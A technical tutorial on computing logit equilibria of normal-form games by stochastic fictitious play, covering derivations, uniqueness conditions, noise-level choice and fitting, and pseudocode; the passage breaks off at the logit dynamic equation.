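# Computing Logit Equilibria by Stochastic Fictitious Play

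## What a logit equilibrium is

A logit equilibrium is a prediction of how people will play a game when they usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Economists use it mostly to analyse laboratory experiments, where subjects make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more. Each player's choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs, which depend on what the other players do, and at an equilibrium all the probabilities are consistent with one another. Except in the simplest games, no formula gives these probabilities, so economists have to compute them numerically. One method is based on stochastic fictitious play, a model of players who learn from how often their opponents have chosen each action. The method starts from arbitrary strategies and repeatedly moves them part of the way towards a smoothed best response.

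### Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the game below, two players each choose Heads or Tails. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

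Player 1 wants to match, and would much rather match on Heads. Player 2 wants a mismatch and does not care which.

A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each of a player's actions, and a strategy profile contains one mixed strategy for each player. Let p be the probability that player 1 plays Heads and q the probability that player 2 does. A player's expected payoff vector lists each action's average payoff against the others' strategies. In this game, with Heads listed first, the vector is (9q, 1 − q) for player 1 and (1 − p, p) for player 2.

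A best response is a strategy that maximises expected payoff. Player 1's best response is Heads when q is above 0.1 and Tails when q is below 0.1; at 0.1 every strategy is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In this game no pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium, because one player always wants to switch. Both players must therefore mix, and a player is willing to mix only when both actions have the same expected payoff. Setting 9q = 1 − q gives q = 0.1, and setting 1 − p = p gives p = 0.5.

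Oddly, player 1's strategy of 0.5 depends only on player 2's payoffs, and the 9 has no effect on it.

### The logit response and its two derivations

The logit response replaces the best response with something smoother. If a player's actions have expected payoffs u₁, …, uₙ, the logit response plays action i with probability

exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

The number τ > 0 is the noise level. As τ approaches 0 the formula approaches an exact best response, and as τ grows it approaches uniform random play. At τ = 1, an action that pays one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Only payoff differences count, so adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs changes nothing. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, contrast this with an older rule from psychology that makes probabilities proportional to the payoffs themselves. The older rule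 breaks down when payoffs are negative, and its predictions shift when somebody adds a constant. (They write the logit formula with a precision λ = 1/τ, the quantity that this reference calls rationality.)

Where does the exponential come from? One answer starts from experiments in which psychologists asked people which of two lights was brighter. People seldom erred when the difference was large and came close to guessing when it was small, as if each light's perceived brightness were its true brightness plus a random error. The same model works for payoffs. Before choosing, the player receives a private random shock εᵢ to the payoff of each action, and then takes the action with the largest total uᵢ + εᵢ. Let the shocks be independent, and let each follow the extreme-value distribution, for which the probability of a shock below x is

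F(x) = exp(−exp(−x/τ − γ)).

Here γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, which makes the average shock zero. The standard deviation of a shock is about 1.28τ.

Action i wins if every rival shock εⱼ stays below εᵢ + uᵢ − uⱼ. When εᵢ takes the value x, the probability of this is the product of F(x + uᵢ − uⱼ) over all the other actions j. Now substitute z = exp(−x/τ − γ). Each factor turns into exp(−z · exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)), the density of εᵢ contributes exp(−z) dz, and z runs from 0 to infinity. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which leaves a single easy integral:

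P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−zS) dz = 1/S, where S = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ).

Multiply the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(uᵢ/τ) and the logit response appears.

The other derivation has no shocks in it. The player chooses the probabilities y₁, …, yₙ directly, and maximises

Σⱼ yⱼuⱼ − τ Σⱼ yⱼ ln yⱼ.

The first sum is the expected payoff. The rest is τ times the entropy of the strategy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability: zero for a definite action, and ln n for uniform play over n actions. One can think of the player as paying a cost for precision. With a multiplier μ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, the first-order condition for action j is

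uⱼ − τ(ln yⱼ + 1) − μ = 0,

so yⱼ equals exp(uⱼ/τ) times a factor that is the same for every action. Rescaling to make the probabilities sum to 1 gives the logit response again. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum. And because the slope of −y ln y grows without limit as y approaches 0, the player never drops an action altogether.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, state these two results side by side. Their revised version, *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (2002), extends the match beyond the logit case. If the shocks have a density that is positive everywhere and the choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs, some cost function reproduces those probabilities exactly. The converse is false, because with four or more actions no distribution of shocks reproduces the choices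 produced by the cost −Σⱼ ln yⱼ. They also show that, among rules that choose each action in proportion to some increasing, differentiable function of its own payoff, the logit formula is the only one that either derivation can produce.

The shock derivation describes what a player does in a single round. The entropy derivation makes the response the solution of a smooth optimisation problem, and several convergence proofs for stochastic fictitious play depend on this.

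### The equilibrium and why one exists

A logit equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is the logit response to the others' strategies. For the Heads-and-Tails game this means two equations in two unknowns:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10q − 1)/τ))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2p)/τ))

The payoff from Heads minus the payoff from Tails is 10q − 1 for player 1 and 1 − 2p for player 2. Neither equation is a solution by itself, because each has the other player's unknown probability on its right-hand side.

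That a solution exists follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The strategy profiles of a finite game form such a set. The map that sends each profile to the profile of logit responses is continuous, because expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities and the denominator of the logit formula is never zero. A point that this map leaves in place is a logit equilibrium. The theorem supplies no method for finding the point, and it leaves open whether there are several. (The Heads-and-Tails game has exactly one. In the first equation p rises with q, in the second q falls as p rises, and two such curves cross only once.)

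McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced quantal response equilibrium, which generalizes the logit equilibrium. It is a fixed point of the same kind but allows other distributions of the payoff shocks; extreme-value shocks give the logit case. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) added an equivalence with Bayesian games, which are games of private information. In that interpretation, players need not be making mistakes, because each one chooses the best action after seeing a private shock. The choice looks random only to those who cannot see the shock.

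Because the general concept leaves the choice of shocks open, it can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a simple example in which one player chooses between two actions worth 1 and 2. The better action has no shock. The worse one has a shock of 2 with probability r, and otherwise a negative shock just large enough to bring the average to zero. The player then takes the worse action with probability r, which can be as close to 1 as we like. This can't happen if the shocks are independent and identically distributed, because the better action is then always more likely to be chosen. The logit equilibrium makes that assumption and also fixes the shape of the distribution, which leaves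 τ as the only free parameter, so the criticism applies much more to the general theory than to the logit version.

### Why player 1's own payoff now matters

At τ = 1, the two equations for the Heads-and-Tails game have the solution p ≈ 0.894 and q ≈ 0.313. If player 1 plays Heads with probability 0.894, player 2 expects a payoff of 0.106 from Heads and 0.894 from Tails. The gap of 0.788 makes player 2 exp(0.788) ≈ 2.2 times as likely to play Tails as Heads, so q ≈ 0.313. Given that q, player 1 expects about 2.82 from Heads and 0.69 from Tails. This gap of 2.13 makes player 1 about 8.4 times as likely to play Heads as Tails, so p ≈ 0.894.

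In the logit equilibrium, player 1 plays Heads nearly nine times in ten, compared with one time in two in the Nash equilibrium. Player 1 can't favour Heads in the Nash equilibrium because player 2 would respond by always playing Tails. A noisy player 2 responds less sharply. Playing Tails instead of Heads raises player 2's expected payoff by only 0.788, and at τ = 1 player 2 still plays Heads with probability 0.313. That is more than three times the 0.1 at which player 1 would be indifferent, so Heads gives player 1 a much higher expected payoff than Tails, and player 1 plays it more often. Player 1's payoffs now directly enter the equation for player 1's own strategy, whereas in the Nash equilibrium they determine only player 2's strategy.

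The difference is clear when only the top-left payoff varies. Each pair below gives the probability that player 1 plays Heads, then the probability that player 2 does.

| Player 1's payoff when both play Heads | Nash equilibrium | Logit equilibrium at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.722, 0.391 |
| 9 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.894, 0.313 |

Jack Ochs ran an experiment with the 4-to-1 version of the game, and McKelvey and Palfrey used the data in their original paper. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recomputed their fits, with payoffs converted to 1982 US cents. In rounds 33 to 48, subjects in the roles of players 1 and 2 chose Heads with frequencies 0.610 and 0.302, very close to the 0.614 and 0.301 of the best-fitting logit equilibrium. The first sixteen rounds fit less well, with a frequency of 0.527 for player 1 against 0.616 in the fitted equilibrium.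 In the last four rounds player 1's frequency fell to 0.455. No logit equilibrium of this game puts it below one half, so the fitting procedure ended up at the Nash equilibrium. Each block of rounds also got its own noise level, which makes a close fit easier to get when there are only two frequencies to match. On balance the data support the effect, since player 1 leaned towards Heads in every block except the short last one.

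The feedback between noisy players can have a much larger effect than this. In the traveler's dilemma, two players name prices and each has a reason to undercut the other. In some versions, the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the price range, but Goeree and colleagues note that the logit equilibrium can put almost all its probability at the top.

### From fictitious play to its stochastic version

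Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traces fictitious play to an unpublished report that George W. Brown wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1949 and to his better-known 1951 paper, which presented it as an algorithm for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Two imaginary players play the same game repeatedly, and each plays a best response to how often the opponent has chosen each action so far. Brown's players took turns to update, but nearly all later authors have them update at the same time. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which they do not.

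Convergence of frequencies is enough for someone who only wants to find the equilibrium, but it is much less satisfying as an account of how people might learn to play a mixed strategy. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) made this complaint in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, a working paper whose journal version followed in 1993. The problem is that a small change in beliefs can completely change the exact best response. In the Heads-and-Tails game, player 1 plays Heads for certain if they believe that q is 0.11, but Tails for certain if they believe that it is 0.09. Beliefs may converge to 0.1, but unless they reach it exactly, player 1 never randomises, let alone with probability 0.5. An observer sees long runs of one action followed by long runs of the other.

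Fudenberg and Kreps give an example in which fictitious play has a nearly absurd result. Two players each have two actions. Both earn nothing on the main diagonal of the payoff table, while off it one earns 2 and the other 1, with the roles reversed between the two cells. If they start with identical beliefs, by symmetry they land on the diagonal in the first round, their beliefs stay identical, and they land on it again in every later round. Their frequencies of play converge to the mixed Nash equilibrium of two-thirds and one-third, at which each player should average 2/3 per round, but they earn nothing in every round and never notice the pattern.

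The remedy came from John Harsanyi, who in 1973 had reinterpreted mixed strategies by adding small private shocks to the players' payoffs. Fudenberg and Kreps added such shocks to every round of fictitious play. Each player still picks the best action given their beliefs and that round's shock, but the choice is random to everyone else, and its probabilities change continuously with the player's beliefs. With extreme-value shocks and τ = 1, the beliefs 0.11 and 0.09 lead player 1 to play Heads with probabilities 0.525 and 0.475, instead of the 1 and 0 given by exact best responses. Actual play can now converge along with beliefs. Fudenberg and Kreps proved that, under mild conditions on the shocks, it does so with probability one from any initial beliefs in two-player games with two actions each whose only Nash equilibrium is fully mixed.

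One of those conditions is that the shocks stay within a bounded range, which extreme-value shocks do not. Hofbauer and Sandholm work with shocks that can take any value, so their version of stochastic fictitious play includes the logit case. Each round, every player draws an action from the logit response to the frequencies of the opponents' past actions. On average, those frequencies move towards the logit response, and a computer can calculate this average movement without drawing any actions.

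## Choosing the noise level and the payoff scale

The user first has to choose τ, and its value means little without knowing the units of the payoffs. The logit response depends on payoffs only through the ratios uᵢ/τ, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving τ. At τ = 1, the Heads-and-Tails game has its logit equilibrium at 0.894 and 0.313. A user who enters the same payoffs in cents, with 900 in the top-left cell, needs τ = 100 to get that answer. Leaving τ at 1 gives 0.511 and 0.100, which is almost the Nash equilibrium.

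Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria, because it never changes which action is best. It can change the logit equilibria, even if only one player's payoffs are rescaled. Multiplying only player 2's payoffs by ten, for example, has the same effect as dividing player 2's noise by ten. Anyone who rescales a game should therefore apply the same factor to every player's payoffs and to τ.

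Many authors rescale payoffs first, but they use different ranges. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, put all payoffs between −1 and 1. Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, subtract the smallest payoff and then divide by the largest, so that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Converting a game that fills the first range to the second halves its payoff differences, so τ must also be halved, for example from 0.1 to 0.05, to keep the same logit equilibria.

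Papers also differ in whether their parameter increases with noise or with rationality. In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) present Albatross, a program that plays simultaneous-move games and computes logit equilibria by stochastic fictitious play. They call their parameter "temperature" and write it τ, as Faizal and colleagues do, but theirs is the rationality λ. Their printed entropy formula also lacks its minus sign, which needs to be restored before the formula is used in code. In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) use the noise level itself but call it the exploration rate.

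| Source | Symbol | Uniform random play at | Value equivalent to a noise level of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faizal and colleagues | τ | ∞ | 0.1 |
| Hussain and colleagues | T | ∞ | 0.1 |
| Shukla and colleagues | λ | 0 | 10 |
| Mahlau and colleagues | τ | 0 | 10 |

Confusing a rationality parameter with a noise level can greatly change the choice probabilities. At a rationality of 10, an action whose payoff is one unit higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, but at a noise level of 10 it is only 1.1 times as likely. The formula shows which parameter is being used, because a rationality multiplies the payoff inside the exponential and a noise level divides it.

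### How much payoff the noise costs

Someone who wants an approximate Nash equilibrium needs to know how much each player loses by not playing an exact best response. The entropy derivation of the logit response gives a bound almost immediately. The logit response y maximises expected payoff plus τH(y), where H is the entropy. The player could instead have played the best action for certain, which earns the highest payoff and has zero entropy. The logit response must score at least as well as that, so

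Σⱼ yⱼuⱼ + τH(y) ≥ maxᵢ uᵢ.

Entropy is never more than ln n for n actions, and rearranging gives

maxᵢ uᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼuⱼ ≤ τH(y) ≤ τ ln n.

With 6 actions and τ = 0.1, a player loses at most 0.1 × ln 6 ≈ 0.18. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, that is 18% of the range. The Nash gap is the sum of all players' losses, so for two players it is at most 0.36. Faizal and colleagues use this bound to choose τ, setting τ = ε/(2 ln n) in a two-player game to guarantee a Nash gap of at most ε. For a gap of at most 0.01 with 6 actions, this gives τ ≈ 0.0028.

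The actual loss is smaller. Taking logarithms of the logit formula shows that uᵢ equals τ ln yᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Substituting this into the loss gives

loss = τ (ln y_max + H(y)),

where y_max is the probability of the likeliest action. Hussain and colleagues obtained this expression from the rest points of a learning process. It lets a user read off the loss from the equilibrium probabilities without going back to the payoffs. In the Heads-and-Tails game at τ = 1, player 1 loses 0.226 and player 2 loses 0.246, against a bound of 0.693 each.

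They also found that the largest value of the expression is τW((n − 1)/e), where W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of w ↦ w·exp(w). The worst case is a game with one good action and n − 1 equally bad ones. For 6 actions at τ = 0.1, the loss peaks when the good action's payoff is 0.18 higher than that of the other five. The player then chooses it 55% of the time and loses 0.081 on average. With a larger payoff difference, the player would lose more from each mistake but make fewer of them.

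| Number of actions | Bound τ ln n at τ = 0.1 | Largest possible loss at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.179 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.461 | 0.263 |

So for 6 actions, the simple bound is too pessimistic by more than a factor of two, and a user who relies on the sharper bound can get the same guarantee with about twice the noise.

The probabilities can be far from a Nash equilibrium even when a player's loss is small. Player 1 loses only 0.226 in a game with a payoff of 9, but plays Heads far more often than in the Nash equilibrium.

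### Several equilibria at low noise

Lowering τ tightens the bound on the loss, but it can also create additional equilibria. Consider a coordination game in which two players each choose between two actions. Both earn +1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they don't. Let x be the probability that player 1 plays the first action minus the probability that they play the second, and let y be the same difference for player 2. Against y, player 1 expects y from the first action and −y from the second, so the logit response is

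x = (exp(y/τ) − exp(−y/τ)) / (exp(y/τ) + exp(−y/τ)) = tanh(y/τ).

Likewise y = tanh(x/τ). The two differences must be equal. If x were larger than y, then y = tanh(x/τ) would be larger than x = tanh(y/τ), because tanh is increasing, and this is a contradiction. The same argument rules out y being larger than x, so both equations reduce to x = tanh(x/τ).

One solution is always x = 0, where both players choose at random. Any others are where the curve tanh(x/τ) meets the line x away from zero. The curve has slope 1/τ at zero and flattens as x grows. If τ is at least 1, the curve starts no steeper than the line and stays below it for all positive x, so there is no positive solution. If τ is below 1, the curve first rises above the line. Because it keeps flattening and never reaches 1, it then crosses the line exactly once. The same holds for negative x by symmetry, so there are three equilibria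 when τ is below 1 and only x = 0 otherwise.

| τ | Solutions for x | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0, ±0.525 | 0.5, 0.763 or 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 0, ±0.776 | 0.5, 0.888 or 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0, ±0.958 | 0.5, 0.979 or 0.021 |

The outer equilibria appear at x = 0 when τ drops below 1 and move apart quickly. As τ approaches 0, they approach the two Nash equilibria in which the players always coordinate, while x = 0 is also a Nash equilibrium at any noise level. The starting point determines which equilibrium the iteration finds. The threshold depends on the payoff scale. If the payoffs are 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, all the differences halve and the threshold is τ = 0.5.

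### How much noise guarantees a single equilibrium

Every finite game has a noise level above which its logit equilibrium is unique, because a very noisy player barely reacts to what the others do. If everyone's reaction is smaller than the change that caused it, the map from strategy profiles to logit responses is a contraction, meaning it brings any two distinct profiles closer together. The map leaves each equilibrium unchanged, so there cannot be two. Applying the map repeatedly also converges to the equilibrium from any starting point, even without damping.

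To quantify this, let θ be the most that one opponent can change a player's payoff from any given action by switching actions. Suppose each of N players shifts at most probability m from some actions to others.

1. A player's expected payoff from each action changes by at most θm for each opponent, and so by at most d = (N − 1)θm in total.
2. If the payoffs change by amounts vᵢ, the logit probabilities change at the rate yᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)/τ, where v̄ is the average of the vᵢ weighted by the yᵢ. The probability that moves between actions is half the sum of the absolute changes. This is at most 1/(2τ) times the standard deviation of the vᵢ, which cannot exceed d because every vᵢ lies between −d and d.

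The new shift is therefore at most (N − 1)θm/(2τ), and this is smaller than m whenever

τ > (N − 1)θ/2.

In the coordination game, N = 2 and θ = 2, so the condition is τ > 1. The extra equilibria disappear at exactly this threshold.

The published conditions of this type are stricter. Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, proved a contraction when 2ωθ < 1, where ω is the largest total rationality of any player's opponents. If all players have the same noise level, this means τ > 2(N − 1)θ. This condition is four times as strict because their estimates lose a factor of two in each of the two steps. Bravo (2011), in *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games*, showed that the equilibrium remains unique down to half their noise threshold, τ > (N − 1)θ. In this range every equilibrium is a stable rest point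 of the learning process, and the Poincaré–Hopf theorem rules out several rest points that are all stable.

*On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria and its application to network games* (Melo, 2022) gives a different condition for uniqueness. Suppose that all players adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest, with the entropy term included. The logit equilibrium is unique if these adjustments always pull any two strategy profiles towards each other, with a strength at least proportional to the distance between them. Hussain and colleagues worked out a noise level that guarantees this. The entropy term pulls the profiles together with a strength of at least τ per unit of distance. In a two-player game with payoff matrices A and B, each with its own player's actions as rows, the payoffs push them apart with a strength of at most ½‖A + Bᵀ‖ per unit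 of distance, where the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The equilibrium is therefore unique if τ > ½‖A + Bᵀ‖. In a zero-sum game A + Bᵀ is zero, so the equilibrium is unique at every noise level.

| Sufficient condition for two players | Coordination game | Heads-and-Tails game |
|---|---|---|
| τ > θ/2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| τ > ½‖A + Bᵀ‖ (Hussain and colleagues) | 2 | 4.6 |
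| τ > θ (Bravo) | 2 | 9 |
| τ > 2θ (Cominetti and colleagues) | 4 | 18 |
| True threshold | 1 | none: always unique |

The right-hand column shows that these conditions can be much too cautious. Some of the excess is easy to remove by subtracting a constant from all of a player's payoffs against a given opposing action, which leaves the logit response unchanged but can reduce θ. Centring player 1's payoffs in this way cuts θ from 9 to 5, and the threshold in the first condition from 4.5 to 2.5.

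In large games the factor N − 1 is a bigger problem, but only if every player affects every other. For games in which players interact only with their neighbours in a network, Hussain and colleagues replace it with the largest number of neighbours any player has. A ring of fifteen players then needs no more noise than a ring of five, while fifteen players who all interact need seven times as much. Cominetti and colleagues study a traffic game in which each driver chooses one of several parallel routes, and one more driver adds at most δ to a route's travel time. The equilibrium is unique if τ > δ, however many drivers there are. If travel times rise linearly, or if all the drivers are identical, τ > δ/2 is enough. With less noise than this, several equilibria can coexist, and identical drivers may end up choosing routes with different probabilities.

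The noise level needed to guarantee a unique equilibrium is usually too high for a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium. For example, with two players, 6 actions each and payoffs that fill the range from −1 to 1, the contraction argument requires τ above 1, while the simple bound guarantees a Nash gap below 0.01 only when τ is below about 0.0028. Faizal and colleagues therefore set the contraction case aside and analyse small τ, where they can rely on the game being zero-sum. For games without such structure, a user can start the iteration from several different points, or begin with a high τ and lower it during the run, but neither method proves that the equilibrium is unique.

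### Fitting the noise level to observed choices

If the aim is to predict behaviour, τ should come from data. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the noise level that makes the observed choices most probable. The algebra is simpler with the rationality λ = 1/τ. Let aₖ be the action chosen in observation k, and let uₖ(a) be the expected payoff of action a at that point. The logarithm of the probability of all the choices is

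ℓ(λ) = Σₖ [λuₖ(aₖ) − ln Σₐ exp(λuₖ(a))].

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to λ is the total expected payoff of the actions that people chose, minus the total that the logit response would earn at rationality λ. The two totals are equal at the best estimate. The logit response earns more as λ rises, so the slope falls and the log-likelihood has a single maximum, which a simple line search can find.

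Suppose one of two actions is worth 0.5 more than the other, and people choose it 80 times out of 100. The odds are 4 to 1, so λ = ln 4 / 0.5 ≈ 2.77 and τ ≈ 0.36. The standard error of λ is about 0.5, which gives a 95% interval for τ of roughly 0.27 to 0.56. This interval is wide for 100 choices. If people had chosen the better action every time, the likelihood would keep rising with λ and there would be no finite estimate. If they had chosen it less than half the time, the best-fitting non-negative λ would be 0, which means infinite noise.

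Mahlau and colleagues use this method in Albatross to estimate, during a game, how rational the other players are. The estimates settle within 20 to 30 moves. In a tournament of Battlesnake, a game in which snakes try to outlive one another on a grid, a version of the program AlphaZero scored 9.99 on a rationality scale that stopped at 10. From an estimate so close to the limit, we can conclude little more than that the player was at least that rational.

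The payoffs uₖ(a) depend on what each player expected the others to do, and deciding this is the harder part. Albatross assumes that the others play the strategies its own network has learned for the highest rationality. Economists who fit a logit equilibrium assume instead that players' expectations are correct. The payoffs then change with λ, so the computer has to solve for a new equilibrium at every trial value, and the likelihood can have more than one peak. Where several equilibria exist, as in the coordination game below τ = 1, the likelihood also depends on which one the solver returns. Computing the payoffs from the observed frequencies of the others' actions takes less computation. This keeps the payoffs fixed and restores the single maximum, but it treats noisy frequencies as exact.

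Fitting a single τ also assumes that players care about the payoffs in the table, in those units, and that one noise level describes everyone in the data. One noise level may not fit a group whose members differ. For example, if three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, and half the group always chooses the best action while the other half chooses uniformly at random, the group's frequencies are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. No logit response can produce these frequencies, because it assigns the second action a higher probability than the third unless it assigns all three the same probability.

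Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, tested quantal response equilibrium, the broader theory, without fitting τ or assuming the logit formula. If players respond to payoffs in the same noisy way in two games, the sum over actions of the change in expected payoff times the change in probability cannot be negative. Longer cycles of games give further inequalities. Using laboratory data from several versions of the Heads-and-Tails game, they rejected the theory for the pooled data, although the results for individuals were more favorable to it. A poor choice of τ cannot explain that rejection, so it is safer to use a τ fitted to pooled data to summarize one experiment than to carry it over to another game.

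## Running the iteration

Once the user has chosen τ, a loop computes the logit equilibrium. Each pass computes every action's expected payoff against the other players' current strategies, converts those payoffs into logit responses, and moves each strategy a fraction α of the way towards its response.

### The algorithm

```
input: payoff tables, noise level τ, step sizes α_1, α_2, ...,
       tolerance, maximum number of iterations T

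for each player i:
    x_i = starting strategy

for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    for each player i:
        u_i = expected payoff of each action against the others' x
        w_i = exp((u_i - max(u_i)) / τ)
        b_i = w_i / sum(w_i)                  # the logit response
    residual = largest value over i of  sum(|b_i - x_i|) / 2
    if residual < tolerance: stop and return x
    for each player i:
        x_i = x_i + α_t * (b_i - x_i)

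report that the iteration has not converged
```

Faizal and colleagues use the same update for two-player zero-sum games, but run it for a fixed number of iterations instead of testing for convergence. The new strategy is a weighted average of two strategies, so its probabilities are never negative and still sum to 1.

The loop computes every player's response before it changes any strategy. If the code overwrites each strategy as soon as its response is ready, the players move in turn instead of simultaneously, which changes the path but not the equilibria. The NumPy program in CyberCat Institute's *exploring best response dynamics* (2024), a blog post about random games, updates the players in turn.

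The residual in this code is the largest amount of probability that any player would have to shift between actions to reach the logit response. The length of the last step is a poor substitute because it equals α times the distance to the logit response. It can therefore be small far from an equilibrium if α is small.

The iteration usually starts from uniform random play, as in Faizal et al. and Mahlau et al. This can be misleading in symmetric games. In the coordination game of the previous section, uniform play is a logit equilibrium at every noise level, so an iteration that starts there stays there and does not reach the other two equilibria. Using a few random starting points avoids this problem.

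The line that subtracts max(u_i) prevents overflow. In double precision, exp(z) overflows when z exceeds about 709, and at τ = 0.01 a payoff of 8 gives z = 800. After the subtraction, the largest exponent is exactly 0 and the sum of the exponentials lies between 1 and the number of actions. The probabilities don't change, because the logit response depends only on payoff differences. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses the method's rounding errors and confirms that it avoids overflow. Actions whose payoffs are more than about 745τ below the best one get a probability of exactly zero. These zeros are harmless in the loop, but code that later computes the entropy has to treat 0 × ln 0 as 0.

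*Use stochastic fictitious play*, a guide to the Python game theory library Nashpy, includes a game with payoffs up to 141. The game produces an error at the default noise level, τ = 0.1, where the exponent would be 1,410. The guide recommends rescaling the payoffs, but dividing them by ten changes the equilibrium unless τ is also divided by ten, which brings the exponent back to 1,410. Subtracting the maximum exponent from all the exponents avoids the error without changing the game.

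### What an iteration costs

In a game with N players who have n actions each, each player's payoff table has nᴺ entries, one for every combination of actions. To find the expected payoffs of one player's actions, the program averages that player's table over the first opponent's strategy, then averages the result over the second opponent's, and so on. The first average takes nᴺ multiplications and leaves a table n times smaller, so each later average takes n times fewer multiplications than the one before. The total for all players is about N × nᴺ multiplications per iteration, and never more than twice that. The logit formula adds only N × n exponentials.

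With two players, this amounts to two matrix-vector products, and even a thousand actions each take only two million multiplications. The number of players matters much more:

| Players and actions per player | Numbers in the payoff tables | Memory at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1,000 | 2 million | 16 MB |
| 8 and 8 | 134 million | 1.1 GB |
| 9 and 9 | 3.5 billion | 28 GB |
| 10 and 10 | 100 billion | 800 GB |

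CyberCat Institute reached the limit of a laptop at eight players with eight actions.

Larger games are feasible only if their payoffs have some structure. In a network game, for example, a player's payoff may be the sum of separate two-player games with each neighbour. With 15 players on a ring and 6 actions per player, each iteration then takes about 1,080 multiplications, compared with about seven trillion with full payoff tables.

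### Drawing actions or computing with probabilities

The loop above contains no randomness. Mahlau and colleagues call it stochastic fictitious play, but in the original model the players draw actions. Let aₜ be the list with a 1 for the action that a player draws in round t and 0 for the others, and let zₜ be that player's frequencies after t rounds. The new average is

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + (1/t)(aₜ − zₜ₋₁).

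The pseudocode for the damped update becomes stochastic fictitious play when α_t is 1/t and the last line uses a single action drawn from the logit response b_i instead of b_i itself. With three or more players, Hofbauer and Sandholm have each player record every opponent's action frequencies separately, which matches how the loop calculates expected payoffs. Players could instead record how often each combination of opponents' actions occurred, which would let them notice correlations between opponents' actions.

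Sampling actions is a slow way to compute an equilibrium. In matching pennies, where each player chooses each side half the time in equilibrium, the error in a player's frequency after many rounds is about as large as in the same number of coin tosses. Its standard deviation is 0.005 after 10,000 rounds, and reducing it to 0.0005 takes a million rounds. The version without sampling reaches that accuracy in about 50 iterations at τ = 0.5 with a suitable α.

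Sampling is useful for simulating how people learn, or when nobody has the payoff table. Faizal and colleagues also analyse players who observe only their own payoffs. Each player estimates what every action earns, and after each round corrects the estimate for the action just played. The correction is divided by the probability of playing that action, so that on average the estimates for rarely played actions adjust as fast as the others. When the probability is close to zero, the corrections become very large, which makes the estimates noisy. Each player then moves their strategy part of the way towards the logit response to the estimates.

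Nashpy's method also draws actions. According to Nashpy's reference page *Stochastic fictitious play*, it adds a random number between 0 and a limit called `epsilon_bar` to each expected payoff before applying the logit formula. The logit formula already represents random payoff shocks, so this is a second source of noise. At the default settings, the added noise changes the odds between two actions by a factor of at most 1.1 in any round. In one documented run, with both the noise level (`etha`) and the limit at 0.1, the factor can be as high as 2.7. The play frequencies are a better estimate of the equilibrium than the mixed strategy that the program returns for the last round. After 10,000 rounds of that run, the first player had chosen the three actions 3,300, 3,293 and 3,407 times, but the returned strategy was 0.335, 0.415 and 0.250.

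The two runs use different games, although the same page presents the second run as proof that suitable parameters can make a non-convergent game converge. In the first game, the diagonal payoffs are 0. In the second they are ½, so the two players' payoffs always add up to 1. The noise level is 0.1 in both runs. The second run converges because its game is constant-sum, and the parameters contribute little.

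### Why small steps follow a differential equation

In stochastic fictitious play, the average of the drawn action aₜ is the logit response to the current frequencies. Write L(z) for the profile of logit responses to z. The expected change in round t is therefore

(1/t)(L(zₜ₋₁) − zₜ₋₁).

If we treat the step size as a small amount of time, the expected change per unit of time is L(z) − z. This gives the logit dynamic,

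dz/ds = L(z) − z,

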